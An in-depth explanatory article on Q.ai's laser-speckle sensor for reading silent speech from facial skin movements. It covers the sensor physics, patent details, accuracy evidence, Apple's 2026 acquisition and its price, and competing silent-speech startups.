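A tilt of 0.1 milliradians, about six thousandths of a degree, produces a shift of about 2 micrometres at a sensor one centimetre away. Across a laser spot one millimetre wide, the same tilt raises one edge by only 0.1 micrometres relative to the other, roughly a thousandth of the width of a hair.

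A camera can detect a shift of 2 micrometres if the speckle grains aren't much larger than that. The formula for PrimeSense's projected pattern also gives the size of these grains, λL/D, where λ is the wavelength, L the distance to the sensor and D the width of the laser spot. At a wavelength of 850 nanometres and a distance of one centimetre, the grains are 8.5 micrometres across, so the shift is about a quarter of a grain. Dividing the shift by the grain size gives 2αD/λ, which doesn't depend on distance. A sensor beside the cheek can therefore be as sensitive as one across the room, provided its pixels are small enough to resolve the finer grains.

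The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The laser and the sensor both face the skin almost head-on.
- The patch of skin under the spot tilts as one rigid piece. If the skin stretches or bends there, the pattern also changes shape.
- The sensor records the pattern some way off the skin, either without a lens or with the lens out of focus. In a sharp image of the skin, a tilt would hardly move the pattern.
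- The laser and the sensor don't move relative to the head. A wobbling earbud could easily shift the pattern as much as a word does.

*Remote laser-speckle sensing of heart sounds for health assessment and biometric identification* (Cester, Starshynov and colleagues, 2022) describes using the same effect to record heart sounds from the skin of the neck. The team used a 4-milliwatt green laser and a camera about a metre away. Their recordings also picked up larger body movements, mostly below 20 cycles a second, so they filtered out everything in that range. Q.ai couldn't do this, because people form only a few syllables a second and much of the signal it wanted would be lost. Its software has to separate speech from chewing, walking and smiling in some other way.

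PrimeSense had also measured shifts in a laser pattern, but it projected the pattern and used the shifts to find an object's shape. Q.ai's sensor tracks the pattern that the skin creates from one moment to the next to measure how the skin moves. It doesn't need a wide gap between the laser and the camera, but it can't measure how far away the cheek is or capture what the face looks like. At one metre, Kinect's smallest depth step was about 2.9 millimetres, nearly 30,000 times the 0.1-micrometre rise in the example above, so a scaled-down PrimeSense sensor could not have read silent speech from a cheek.

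### From pictures to words

When the wearer isn't speaking, the camera takes about 20 pictures a second to save the battery. If the software detects a movement that looks like the start of speech, it raises the rate to between 100 and 200. *Facial movements wake up wearable* (2024), a separate patent on this switching, also describes waking the device with a button. Other possible triggers include a blink, a slightly open mouth or a set sequence of tongue movements.

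Q.ai's filings estimate that facial muscles start preparing for a word 0.1 to 0.5 seconds before any sound comes out. At 20 pictures a second, the camera takes two to ten pictures in that time. With only two, the device could easily miss the beginning of the first word.

In the founders' detailed example, the camera runs even faster, at 500 pictures a second. Each picture has about 1.5 million pixels and is mostly black, because the exposure of around 1/4,000 of a second is long enough to record the laser spots but not the skin around them. For each place on a list, such as the chin, the middle of the jaw or the cheek above the mouth, the software cuts out about 18,000 pixels around the laser spot. It then averages the brightness of the central 2,000 or so.

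This produces one number per spot per picture. The software reduces the camera's 750 million pixel values a second to 500 a second for each spot on the face. Doing this on or next to the camera chip saves power because the device doesn't have to send the full pictures anywhere.

The example uses the average brightness of the central area, which changes when the skin tilts and bright grains move into or out of it. This takes much less computation than measuring the pattern's shift directly, but it loses the direction of the movement. The founders allow for other measures, including recognising particular patterns.

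They chose the exposure time for daylight and a green laser. People nearby would see green spots on the wearer's cheek, so this passage probably describes laboratory equipment. Other Q.ai filings list infrared lasers, which would suit a product better.

The software next divides each spot's signal into overlapping slices, each 27 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds after the previous one starts. It describes each slice with 14 numbers. Five summarise the signal's strength and how often it changes direction, and nine give the strength of different frequencies. The method for those nine uses 16 samples per slice, or about 600 a second. This rate is closer to that of the camera taking 500 pictures a second than to one taking 100 to 200, so the application may mix details from different versions of the system.

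A neural network turns these numbers into words. Its first part, the encoder, condenses the signal and processes it forwards and backwards, so it can interpret each moment using what comes before and after. The second part, the decoder, produces words or speech sounds one at a time, using each to help predict the next. If the device only needs to recognise a fixed list of commands, a simpler network can pick the most likely one.

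The result can be text, such as a draft email, or a synthetic voice. The device can play the voice in the wearer's ear or send it to the other person on a phone call.

### Learning from many faces, then one

The founders planned to train the network first on people of different ages, genders, ethnicities and physical disabilities. They write that they gathered at least several thousand examples for recognising a fixed set of words, and several thousand hours of recordings for transcribing speech. Elsewhere in the same application, they write only that several thousand examples "should typically be gathered", so it is unclear how much Q.ai had recorded by 2023. Collecting thousands of hours would have been feasible for a young company, since ten volunteers recording eight hours a day would produce 3,000 hours in about 38 days.

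They also expanded this data with altered copies of the recordings. The software removes random moments or frequencies from a recording, cuts off its peaks, adds noise or changes its speed slightly. A network trained on these copies should work better when the headset is loose or the wearer talks fast.

The device then adapts to its owner. While the owner talks aloud, a microphone records their voice and the sensor records their skin movements. Ordinary speech recognition turns the voice into text, which labels the movements automatically. A server uses the paired text and movements to adjust the network and sends the new settings to the owner's phone. It can also change which spots on the face the device uses. The founders expected the device to be ready within minutes of someone putting it on.

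This way of getting training data works only if people's faces move in much the same way when they mouth a word as when they say it aloud. For someone with a speech disorder, the founders suggest starting with a network trained on people who can speak, provided the user's nerves and muscles still work.

The microphone also lets the wearer use the device as a normal headset, and the software can compare sounds with skin movements to check that the sensing head points at the right part of the cheek. If the head is misaligned, the device prompts the wearer to move it. The version on a spectacle frame can also carry electrodes on the nose and temples that pick up electrical activity in the muscles. These would give the network a second source of information, but unlike the optical sensor, they have to touch the skin.

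*Silent speech detection with audio feedback*, an application from January 2025, proposes playing the words back to the wearer within 100 milliseconds, or 25 in one version, so that silent speech feels more like talking and the wearer can check what the device understood. The network in the earlier application would have difficulty meeting these targets, because each of its slices is longer than 25 milliseconds and an encoder that processes speech backwards can't start until a stretch of speech ends.

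The same application describes splitting the work among several devices. One earbud could monitor the skin while the other earbud, the charging case or a phone did the calculations. The earbuds could then be smaller and cooler, with longer battery life. So by early 2025, Q.ai was at least thinking about the practical problems of an earbud that people could wear all day.

### Words that look the same

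The founders give "down" and "town" as an example of words the software may not be able to tell apart. The tongue moves in almost the same way for "d" and "t". The sounds differ mainly in the timing of the vocal cords and the breath, and someone who mouths the words silently uses neither. The same is true of "b" and "p", and of "g" and "k". A more sensitive sensor may not help much, because the missing information may never reach the skin.

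Context often resolves the ambiguity. The software can limit its guesses to words the wearer uses, and on a phone call it can also draw on what the other person is saying. For a text message, it can wait until the end of the sentence before choosing the words.

Waiting would cause awkward delays in a live conversation, so the founders propose that the synthetic voice say all the candidates at once. If the software gives "justice" a 50 percent probability, "practice" 30 percent and "lattice" 20 percent, it stretches the three recordings to the same length and mixes them in those proportions. The listener then works out the word from the rest of the sentence, as people do on a bad phone line. The founders don't report testing this on listeners. These three words end alike, so the mixture might be clear at the end and muddled at the start. Less similar words could sound like several people talking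 at once.

### The 2009 experiment

Researchers had recovered speech from secondary speckle long before Q.ai existed. Zalevsky and García, two of the four inventors on PrimeSense's first patent application, published one such experiment with five colleagues in the journal Optics Express in November 2009. Laser Focus World describes a simple set-up of a single laser, usually green, and a deliberately defocused digital camera with a zoom lens or a telescope. The camera recorded an area of 64 by 64 pixels 2,480 times a second. Software recovered the sound by calculating how far the speckle pattern had moved from each picture to the next.

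They ran the outdoor tests at midday in summer, through turbulent air and without any noise removal afterwards. They recovered:

- the sound of a mobile phone from 60 metres away
- one person's speech from 30 metres, using a spot on the back of the head
- another person's speech from 100 metres across a noisy construction site, using a spot on the face
- a heartbeat from 60 metres, using the side of the neck

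In the laboratory, researchers recorded speech from a forehead three metres away with an infrared laser, but Laser Focus World reports no test of how many words a listener could understand.

The experiment also differed from Q.ai's in that the people were speaking aloud. A voice makes the skin vibrate hundreds of times a second, and a camera taking 2,480 pictures a second can follow vibrations of up to 1,240 a second. If they had only mouthed the words, there would have been no voice to recover. Q.ai's normal rate of 100 to 200 pictures a second is too slow to record most of the sound of a voice but fast enough to follow the lips and jaw. Its network has to work out words from muscle movements, which is harder than playing back a vibration.

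Zalevsky and García had moved on to secondary speckle within two years of PrimeSense's October 2005 filing. The University of Valencia lists their patent on detecting motion, which began with an Israeli application in July 2007. Bar-Ilan and Valencia have licensed the patent for homeland security in the Far East.

Q.ai's European patent cites US patent 10,398,314, a later invention from the same research, for monitoring the body with speckle. Zalevsky, García and eight others invented it, and Patent Leaderboard dates it to September 2019. Bar-Ilan and Valencia probably own it, since the two universities jointly handled the earlier invention. It may instead belong to ContinUse Biometrics, a company that grew out of their research and has worked on measuring heart rate and breathing with a phone. None of Q.ai's founders is an inventor on the patent, and there is no public record of Q.ai buying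 or licensing it.

Maizels may have followed Zalevsky and García's work after PrimeSense, but Q.ai could also have learned about secondary speckle from the published paper and patents. There is no evidence of a direct transfer of technology.

### Other uses in the patents

Patent Leaderboard's *Avi Barliya* lists 12 US patents that Q.ai received between February 2024 and June 2025. Several cover uses other than transcribing silent speech.

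Two of the patents are about identity. One covers recognising the wearer from the way their skin moves, and the other covers checking repeatedly that the same person is still wearing the device. It could raise an alarm, for example, if someone else put it on during a bank transfer. Speckle can distinguish between people to some extent, as Cester and colleagues showed with heart sounds. After training on 30 seconds of recordings from each of ten people, their software identified the right person 99.1 percent of the time on the same day and 91.7 percent on a later day. They measured the neck rather than the cheek, but an error rate of about 8 percent among ten people is far too high for a bank. Apple puts the false match rate for Face ID at less than one in a million.

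Another patent covers starting an action when the device detects that the wearer intends to speak, and two more cover interpreting words before the wearer says them aloud. A translation system could use that fraction of a second to start early. This would help with single words and short phrases, but half a second is rarely enough to translate a sentence when the other language puts the verb somewhere else.

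The patent on suppressing other sounds may be the easiest to turn into a product. The sensor only has to detect when the wearer is talking. The software then keeps those parts of the microphone's recording and removes the rest. The system doesn't have to recognise any words, so it doesn't need to tell "down" from "town".

None of the 12 titles mentions emotion, heart rate or breathing, though Q.ai's filings discuss reading emotions and press reports on the sale mentioned all three. The 2009 experiment and Cester and colleagues' work make reading a heartbeat plausible, at least for a person sitting still. Reading emotion is harder. In *Emotion recognition using speckle pattern analysis and k-nearest neighbors classification*, Lupa Yitzhak, Tzabari Kelman, Zalevsky and colleagues shone a few laser spots on people's faces and recognised emotions from the speckle. But the participants made facial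 gestures on purpose, so the experiment tested whether speckle can distinguish expressions, not whether it can detect what someone feels.

### How accurate is it?

No accuracy figure for Q.ai's device is public. The founders write that they could "reconstruct reliably" the words a person articulates, but they don't give the number of words, the number of people or the error rate. They probably have such figures, because their application describes setting aside data for a final test and ranking places on the face by how much each reduces the share of wrong words. A patent grant doesn't establish the device's accuracy either, because examiners don't try it out.

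Other researchers have published results for silent-speech sensors, mostly with very small vocabularies. In *JawSense*, Khanna, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) used an accelerometer, which measures movement, worn at the ear to try to distinguish nine speech sounds. Science News Explores' *New glasses can ‘hear’ what you lip sync — and tell your phone* describes EchoSpeech, a pair of glasses from Cornell University that sends sound waves across the face and analyses the echoes. People wore them while sitting and walking, with loud background noise. In *Remote optical decoding of inner speech in Broca’s area*, Segal, Bar and colleagues (2026) used laser speckle on the scalp to tell whether people were silently thinking "yes" or "no". Zalevsky is a co-author of this study too.

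| System | Sensor | People | Choices | Error rate | Error rate from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JawSense | Accelerometer at the ear | 6 | 9 speech sounds | 8% | 89% |
| EchoSpeech | Sound waves from glasses | 24 | 31 commands | About 5% | 97% |
| Segal and colleagues | Laser speckle on the scalp | 10 | 2 words | 4.3% | 50% |
| Q.ai | Laser speckle on the cheek | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not known |

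EchoSpeech is the most relevant to a consumer product because it tested the most people and the most choices, and its prototype cost less than $100. But choosing among 31 commands is much easier than writing down whatever a person wants to say. Errors also add up across the sounds of a word and the words of a sentence. At JawSense's 92 percent accuracy per sound, a system with independent errors would get about 72 percent of four-sound words right, though context would correct some of the mistakes. JawSense also covered only nine sounds, while English has around 40.

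Segal and colleagues used the technique closest to Q.ai's, but their result is harder to interpret. They aimed the laser at the scalp above Broca's area, a part of the brain involved in planning speech. As a control, they recorded from the forehead, where they expected no useful signal. Their models classified the forehead recordings no better than chance for most volunteers, which the researchers took as evidence that the signal came from Broca's area.

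Their data complicates that conclusion. They report an AUC score, which is 1 when a model separates two words perfectly, 0.5 when it is guessing, and 0 when it always swaps the two words. For seven of the ten volunteers, the forehead score was either 1 or no higher than 0.1. The forehead recordings therefore differed between "yes" and "no", usually in the opposite direction from what the model had learned. Each 20-second clip contained only one of the two words, so the models may have picked up differences between clips, such as the volunteer's posture or the laser's position. Small facial movements could also explain the results. The 4.3 percent error rate is therefore weak evidence about reading the brain, and it may also overstate how well speckle can distinguish words.

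The study suggests that the software works better when it is adjusted to each person. With one minute of recordings of each word from a new volunteer, the software classified 40-millisecond clips correctly 95.7 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 75.2 percent when the researchers used only 20 seconds of each word, and only to choose settings rather than to train the final classifier. When they retested one volunteer a month later, accuracy on one-second clips dropped from 98.5 to 87.1 percent, even after they readjusted the threshold between "yes" and "no".

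Putting a sensor back in exactly the same place may be part of the difficulty. *Sensing technologies for silent speech interfaces*, a review of the field, says that how well these systems work depends partly on a stable link between sensor and body. Q.ai's earbud would have the advantage of sitting close to the face, but its owner would take it out and put it back several times a day.

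## January 2026: Apple buys Q.ai

Apple confirmed on Thursday 29 January 2026 that it had bought Q.ai, which had still not published any accuracy results. Nellis (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Apple acquires Israeli audio AI startup Q.ai*, that Apple did not disclose the terms or its plans for the technology. Apple said only that Q.ai had worked on new uses of machine learning to help devices understand whispered speech and to improve audio in difficult environments.

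Apple's description is narrower than the patents and didn't mention mouthed words, lasers or skin. Nellis took the "facial skin micromovements" from a patent application. A whisper makes a sound, so a microphone can pick up some of it, and the puff of breath after the "t" in "town" helps distinguish it from "down". A device with both a microphone and a skin sensor would therefore interpret whispers more easily than silently mouthed words.

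Johny Srouji, Apple's senior vice president of hardware technologies, praised Q.ai for "new and creative ways to use imaging and machine learning". He said Apple was thrilled to buy the company "with Aviad at the helm". Maizels said the sale would help in "realizing the full potential of what we've created". These statements give little information, though Apple said even less when it bought PrimeSense.

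The two companies said that Maizels, Wexler, Barliya and the rest of Q.ai's 100 employees would join Apple. Calcalist expected them to go to the hardware division under Srouji, Apple's most senior Israeli executive, who, according to Bloomberg, oversees its custom chips. Srouji's statement makes that likely, since Apple would normally choose the executive receiving a team to speak about it.

### The price

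The Financial Times' *Apple buys Israeli start-up Q.AI for close to $2bn* (2026) gave the highest estimate, citing people familiar with the terms. Nellis's single source put the value at about $1.6 billion. Calcalist reported an unattributed estimate of $1.5 billion, then widened it a day later to between $1 billion and $2 billion.

Most other outlets repeated one of these figures, so the number of articles giving a price does not indicate whether it is right. Bloomberg and Globes cited the Financial Times, while UploadVR's *Apple Acquired "Silent Speech" Startup Q.ai* used the Reuters figure. Music Business Worldwide's *Apple acquires AI audio startup Q.ai said to be worth nearly $2bn* gave both.

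The people who knew about the deal may have given prices $400 million apart because they were counting different things. Buyers often promise shares to employees who stay for several years, and one person might include those shares in the price while another leaves them out, though this is a guess.

Apple's accounts allow a rough check. Apple's *Form 10-Q* (2026) has no separate cash-flow line for buying companies, so the cash for Q.ai probably falls under "Other" investing activities. Apple spent $1,584 million under that heading in the six months to 28 March 2026, including $154 million in the first three months, according to its *FY26 Q1 Consolidated Financial Statements*. That leaves $1,430 million for the quarter in which Apple bought Q.ai, compared with $32 million in the same quarter a year earlier.

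If most of that money went to Q.ai's owners, it fits the two lower estimates better than the Financial Times' figure. But it doesn't rule out $2 billion, because Apple could have paid part of the price later or in shares. "Other" also covers unrelated payments and receipts, and it reached $603 million in the last quarter of 2024. The most likely price is about $1.5 billion or $1.6 billion in cash, perhaps with later payments to the staff.

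All three estimates would make Q.ai Apple's second-largest purchase, after the headphone maker Beats, which cost $3 billion in 2014. GV, which knew the price, also ranked it second. According to *What made Q.ai worth $1.5 billion to Apple*, an analysis on CTech, Calcalist's English-language site, Apple had paid $1 billion or more only twice before. The other purchase was Intel's modem business, for $1 billion in 2019. Any price between $1 billion and $3 billion would put Q.ai second, so the ranking doesn't help to choose between the estimates.

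### 100 employees or 270?

On the day of the sale Globes reported that Q.ai employed over 100 people. The next day Globes wrote that the founders would share their proceeds with 270 employees, without explaining the change. (The same article calls both Maizels and Wexler the chief technology officer, so its author may have been in a hurry.)

The larger number, 270, may come from a database. Startup Nation Central lists an "exact count" of 263, which could include contractors, part-time workers or people who had already left. The figure of 100 is more reliable because Nellis attributes it to the companies, which knew how many people were moving to Apple.

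### Who shared the money

Globes estimated that the founders and employees would share about $1 billion, with each founder receiving hundreds of millions. It expected Aleph, Kleiner Perkins and GV to receive $100 million to $150 million each, and Samsung Next, Spark Capital and Matter Venture Partners tens of millions each.

The $1 billion figure is consistent with PitchBook's data at the highest price, $2 billion. According to PitchBook, investors bought 45.8 percent of Q.ai in 2023, which left 54.2 percent for everyone else, or $1.08 billion at that price. For that stake, the founders and staff would receive $1 billion only if Apple paid at least $1.85 billion.

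Their stake may also have been smaller, because PitchBook records only one funding round and GV took part in two, in 2022 and 2023. A company issues new shares in each round, which shrinks the percentage that existing owners hold. If the missing round sold 20 percent of the company, a fairly ordinary amount for a startup, the founders and staff would have kept four fifths of 54.2 percent, or 43.4 percent, regardless of which round came first.

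| Sale price | Founders and staff with 54.2% | Founders and staff with 43.4% |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | $813 million | $650 million |
| $1.6 billion | $867 million | $694 million |
| $2 billion | $1,084 million | $867 million |

Selling 45.8 percent of a company in one round would be unusual, so PitchBook may have combined the two rounds. In that case the middle column gives the better estimate. Its figures still depend on the assumptions that Apple paid everyone the same amount per share and that Q.ai sold no more shares after 2023. If Apple added money to keep the staff, that money would have gone to them and not to the investors.

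The investor payouts Globes reported fit a price below $2 billion better. At $2 billion, the investors' combined 45.8 percent stake is worth $916 million, but the six funds Globes names would together receive at most about $720 million, the total of the top figures in their ranges. Exor, Corner Ventures and Gradient Ventures also invested and could have received the rest, but if the six funds received less than those top figures, these minor investors would have done as well as the leading ones. At $1.5 billion, the stake is worth $687 million, which removes most of the discrepancy.

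Calcalist estimated that investors made about ten times their money on roughly $100 million, which would be about $1 billion. Adding Globes's figure of $1 billion for the founders and staff gives a total of $2 billion, so both newspapers can be right only if the Financial Times's figure is also right. At a price of $1.6 billion, a 45.8 percent stake would have returned about seven times the money if Q.ai had raised $100 million, or about 30 times if it had raised $24.5 million.

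An ordinary employee's payout depends heavily on the headcount. If each founder took $200 million, the least that "hundreds of millions" can mean, $400 million of Globes's $1 billion figure would remain. Split equally, that is $4 million each for 100 employees or about $1.5 million each for 270. The real payments were surely much less equal, since people who join a startup early usually get more shares.

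### Why Apple bought a company with no revenue

The $1.6 billion price was high for a startup with nothing on sale, but it was only about five days' profit for Apple, which made a profit of $29.6 billion in the quarter of the purchase. Apple could afford to buy something that might never work well enough to sell.

CTech argues that Apple was buying a capability for future products rather than a finished product or even a mature technology. It compares the deal with Apple's purchases of Intel's modem business, which followed Apple's struggle to develop its own 5G modems, and of Anobit, an Israeli flash memory company worth about $500 million in 2011. CTech also claims that Apple had tested Q.ai's technology in depth, found no viable alternative and drawn up a plan for integrating it. Some testing is very likely at this price, but CTech cites no source for these claims. The claim that Apple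 found no viable alternative is doubtful, since Apple had applied for a patent on its own laser sensor for silent commands years earlier. That work may have made Q.ai more attractive, because Apple's engineers would have known how hard the problem was and Q.ai held patents on a different way of solving it.

Q.ai may also have been closer to a product than "no product" suggests. SiliconANGLE's *Apple acquires AI startup Q.ai for reported $2B* (2026) reports that the company's job postings described an optical and electronic module for a "mass-production-ready device". The device ran a customised version of Linux, and Q.ai was optimising its AI models to run on small devices rather than in a data centre. Linux usually needs more memory than an earbud has, so this device was probably a larger headset, a pair of glasses or a separate unit that did the processing. Hamid quotes Wexler as writing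 that the company had taken three and a half years "to develop a scifi concept into a product". Wexler had an obvious reason to say so on the day of the sale. The postings give his claim some support, because a company doesn't normally recruit for mass production while it is still testing whether the idea works, but they don't show that customers had used the device.

The team was also part of the attraction. CTech notes that Apple's most important purchases have often been about people: NeXT brought back Steve Jobs, and Beats brought in Jimmy Iovine, who helped launch Apple Music. At $1.6 billion for 100 employees, Apple paid $16 million per person. PrimeSense had about 140 employees after its 2012 layoffs, and if the number was similar at the sale, Apple paid about $2.5 million for each. Talent alone can hardly explain that difference. But Apple couldn't have made much use of the technology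 without the people, since it couldn't have learned from the patents which design worked best.

Calcalist was surprised that Apple had strengthened its audio hardware, where it was already strong, when many observers expected it to buy a large AI company. AirPods are among the most advanced headphones on the market, and a sensor that isolated the wearer's voice on a noisy street would improve them even if silent speech never worked. Apple might also benefit from giving people a new reason to buy the next model. Its sales of wearables, home devices and accessories came to $19.4 billion in the six months to March 2026, only 1 percent more than a year earlier, while iPhone sales grew by 23 percent.

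The case for Q.ai's technology is stronger with glasses than with headphones, because glasses have no keyboard and dictating a private message aloud on a bus is unappealing. UploadVR considers private text entry crucial if smart glasses are to replace phones. The Financial Times presented the purchase as a way for Apple to narrow its gap with Meta, Google and OpenAI in wearable devices for talking to AI.

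Globes put more weight on Apple's general weakness in AI, and connected the purchase with Apple's announcement that it had "abandoned Siri in favor of Google's Gemini". That overstates the announcement, because Apple was keeping Siri and had arranged to use Google's models in it. Q.ai wouldn't have helped much with that weakness, because its neural networks turn movements into words, and Siri still needs another model to understand a request and answer it.

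The best-supported explanation is that Apple wanted a new way for people to speak to the devices they wear, and the team that could build it. This fits Apple's description of the work, the content of the patents and the expected move to Srouji's division. Apple may also have wanted to keep the technology from competitors. Google and Samsung had both invested in Q.ai through their venture arms, so they had at least some chance to learn about it. But no one involved in the sale has given this as a reason, and the same investors could have made an offer.

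### Why the owners sold

Shochat, who sat on Q.ai's board, attributed the sale to the reach of Apple's devices. He joined the final board meeting by video at 2:24 in the morning. According to his essay, which Globes quotes, he was in a bathroom with the lights off so that he wouldn't wake anyone. He also wrote that Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, had personally approved the purchase. Q.ai was the first company that Aleph had sold before announcing that it had invested.

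One advantage of selling to Apple was its reach. A silent-speech sensor has to be built into something people already want to wear, and Q.ai would otherwise have had to design and sell its own headphones or persuade another manufacturer to include the sensor. At PrimeSense, Maizels had seen the drawbacks of relying on another manufacturer, since Microsoft could decide how many sensors to buy and then develop a replacement.

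The other reason was that the founders had failed to raise $200 million. A venture fund would have had to expect Q.ai to earn money from customers or find a buyer later, and Q.ai had no sales from which to estimate either. Apple could justify paying $1.5 billion or more because it only had to believe that the sensor would help it sell more of its own devices.

The two reasons don't conflict. If the founders had raised the $200 million, they might have waited longer to sell, or sold to Apple anyway at a higher price.

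### How the sale compares with PrimeSense's

| | PrimeSense, 2013 | Q.ai, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | About $350 million | $1.5 billion to nearly $2 billion |
| Age at sale | About 8 years | About 3½ years |
| Money raised | About $85 million | $25 million to $100 million |
| Products on sale | Sensors in more than 20 million Kinects | None |
| Founders' estimated proceeds | $50 million to $85 million among five | Hundreds of millions each for three |

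Apple paid four to six times as much for Q.ai as for PrimeSense, or three to four times as much after adjusting for inflation ($350 million in 2013 is worth nearly $500 million in 2026).

Q.ai therefore sold for much more than PrimeSense, even though its technology was less proven. Buyers had been able to see PrimeSense's limits as well as its success, and Microsoft had already replaced its sensor. They had to judge Q.ai on its promise alone. The market had also changed, and Calcalist notes that purchases of AI companies for billions of dollars had become common by 2026.

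Apple's purchase of PrimeSense probably raised the price it paid for Q.ai. Calcalist reports that people thought PrimeSense was unusually expensive in 2013 but now widely regard it as a bargain. Whether it was a bargain depends on how much of Face ID one credits to PrimeSense, and Apple knew that better than any outsider. It had seen Maizels's previous company turn an optical method into a cheap sensor and could reasonably hope that he would do it again.

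By Globes's 2013 estimate, PrimeSense's five founders received an average of $10 million to $17 million each. If Q.ai's three founders each received at least $200 million, they made more than ten times as much. They probably also owned a larger share of their company. PrimeSense's founders received between a seventh and a quarter of the sale price, while $600 million for Q.ai's founders would be 30 percent of a $2 billion price, or 40 percent of $1.5 billion. Q.ai's founders had fewer partners to share with, and they sold before they needed several more rounds of funding.

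Outside developers lost nothing this time, because Q.ai, unlike PrimeSense, had none.

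## Since the sale: Apple's plans, rivals and objections

By early December 2026, ten months after buying Q.ai, Apple had not announced a product that uses Q.ai's technology. When Apple (2026) published its results on 2 November, John Ternus, Tim Cook's successor as chief executive, listed the year's main launches. They included a new kind of iPhone called the iPhone Duo, the first Macs with touch, hardware for the home and a new version of Siri, but nothing that reads silent speech.

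It is too early to conclude much from this. The iPhone X went on sale almost four years after Apple bought PrimeSense. At the same pace, a product based on Q.ai's work would arrive around the end of 2029.

### The team at Apple

Maizels's job title at Apple isn't public. His LinkedIn entry for Q.ai reads "Building something really cool. Can't talk about it. Literally", according to *Apple’s $2B Bet to Skin Read*, a blog post by Ava, a company that makes captioning software for deaf people. Ava attributes his silence to Apple's non-disclosure agreements, but Maizels may have written the joke before the sale, when Q.ai was just as secretive.

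On 20 April Apple (2026) promoted Johny Srouji, the executive who had welcomed Q.ai, to chief hardware officer. He kept the hardware technologies group, which develops chips, cameras and sensors, and took over hardware engineering, which turns such parts into finished products and which Ternus had run. Srouji told employees that he would combine the two groups, according to Calcalist. If Q.ai's team joined his group, as expected, it now has the same boss as the engineers who build AirPods. That should make it easier to get an unusual sensor into a product, although Srouji also oversees every other Apple device.

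According to Calcalist, when Rony Friedman stepped down as head of Apple's Israeli research centre, Apple replaced him with Tal Inbar, a chip engineer who had arrived with the flash memory company Anobit. The centre mostly designs chips, so the choice of Inbar rather than Maizels doesn't indicate much about Maizels's standing.

Apple's report for the quarter of the purchase doesn't name Q.ai. Companies don't have to describe every small purchase, and Q.ai's likely price of $1.6 billion is only about 0.4 percent of Apple's $371 billion in assets. The value of Apple's intangible assets, such as patents and licences, rose by about $12.8 billion before amortisation in the six months to March. That is about eight times Q.ai's likely price, so most of the increase must have come from something else.

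Apple's accounts for the next quarter show no sign of a second large payment soon after the sale, which slightly strengthens the case that Apple paid mostly in cash at the time. "Other" investing payments, the category that probably includes Q.ai, fell from $1,430 million in the quarter of the purchase to $196 million between April and June, according to Apple's *Q3 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026).

Q.ai's patents don't show what the team is doing now either, since even the one published in May 2026 goes back to a 2022 filing. A patent application first filed after January 2026 would be much better evidence of new work, but patent offices usually keep applications secret for 18 months, so the first ones from Q.ai's team at Apple may not appear until the second half of 2027.

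### Reports about AirPods and glasses

Mark Gurman, a Bloomberg journalist who covers Apple's unreleased products, reported in February that Apple was developing smart glasses, a pendant and new AirPods, all with cameras. Gizchina's *Apple AI Devices Leak* (2026) summarised his report. Apple might start making the glasses in late 2026 and sell them in 2027. Apple has not confirmed these plans.

The reported launch date for the AirPods has changed. In June, TechCentral.ie's *Apple AirPods with cameras may appear in 2027 for AI Siri* (2026) gave it as the end of 2027, citing Gurman. By August, Gurman was reporting that Apple might launch them before the end of 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Apple Could Launch Camera-Equipped AirPods Before the End of 2026* (2026), which also reported that test versions of the iPhone's software contained references to the device. Ternus did not include them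 among the launches he listed in November.

Some commentators assumed that the new AirPods would use Q.ai's technology. Wccftech's *A Neat Little Theory Links Apple’s Acquisition Of Q.ai* describes the idea and rightly calls it a theory. An infrared camera in each earbud would watch the wearer's face so that they could dictate a message or talk to Siri on a busy train without making a sound.

However, Gurman's reports describe outward-facing cameras. They are supposed to show Siri what the wearer is looking at, for example so that it can suggest a meal from the ingredients on the kitchen counter. Q.ai's sensor has to point at the cheek and needs a laser as well as a camera. Wccftech also mentions a patent that Apple received in July 2025, six months before it bought Q.ai, for cameras that detect nearby objects and map depth with something like Face ID's dot projector. That is closer to PrimeSense's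 technology than to Q.ai's.

Apple could still put both kinds of sensor in one earbud. Fitting a camera into the stem would require solving some of the same problems with space, heat and battery life. But the AirPods in these reports don't need Q.ai's technology, so their launch wouldn't show that Apple had started using it.

### Sonera

Apple also bought Sonera, a Californian startup that had developed a sensor for the magnetic fields the brain and body produce. The purchase, which Apple had completed earlier in the year, became public on 8 September 2026 through a notice on the European Commission's website, according to MacRumors' *Apple Acquires Startup Working on 'Breakthrough Sensing Technology'* (2026).

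Nerves and muscles work by moving electric charge, and moving charge creates a magnetic field. Electrodes, the usual way to record this activity, need good contact with the skin. A magnetic field passes through skin, hair and air, so Sonera's sensor doesn't have to touch the body. The main problem is that these fields are millions of times weaker than the Earth's, and a sensor has to pick them out while the wearer walks around near phones and power cables.

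Sonera and Q.ai have no known link apart from their buyer, but their technologies could work together. Q.ai's founders suggested adding electrodes to glasses to record muscle activity, and a magnetic sensor might do the same without touching the skin. Apple might equally use the sensor in a watch that recognises hand gestures, or in a health product unrelated to speech.

### Tacit and Subvocal

Two startups in San Francisco announced silent-speech devices in the last months of 2026. Both use radio waves where Q.ai uses light.

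Tacit unveiled prototype headphones on 1 December. They send a radio signal through the head from one ear to the other, according to TechSpot's *This startup is building headphones that allow you to talk to AI* (2026). As the wearer mouths words, the tongue, lips and jaw distort the signal, and software matches the distortions to words. Guy Wilson, Tacit's co-founder and chief technology officer, compares this to working out the shape of a pool float from its shadow on the bottom of the pool.

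The company began after Tyler Benster, now its chief executive, developed carpal tunnel syndrome from typing, switched to dictation and then strained his voice. In *Chasing silent speech*, Wilson (2026) recalls Benster suggesting in 2019 that they try to decode speech without surgery. Wilson, who was then working in a laboratory that used brain implants, thought the idea sounded far-fetched. They spent about four years on patches that picked up electrical signals from facial muscles. In late 2023 they abandoned the patches for radio, which doesn't require attaching anything to the face.

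Tacit has raised $93.5 million, close to the higher estimate for Q.ai. Most of it, $68.5 million, came in June 2026, five months after Apple's purchase. Tacit's founders and investors told reporters that the purchase was a sign of the field's potential, and it presumably helped Tacit raise money.

Tacit spends some of that money on data. About two dozen hourly workers sit in phone booths in its office between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., silently mouthing passages from books such as *Dracula*. If 24 people each recorded six hours a day, they would produce about 1,000 hours a week, so Tacit could match the several thousand hours mentioned in Q.ai's patent application within a month or two. Victorian novels are full of ordinary English words, and the company can later add modern sentences that are closer to text messages.

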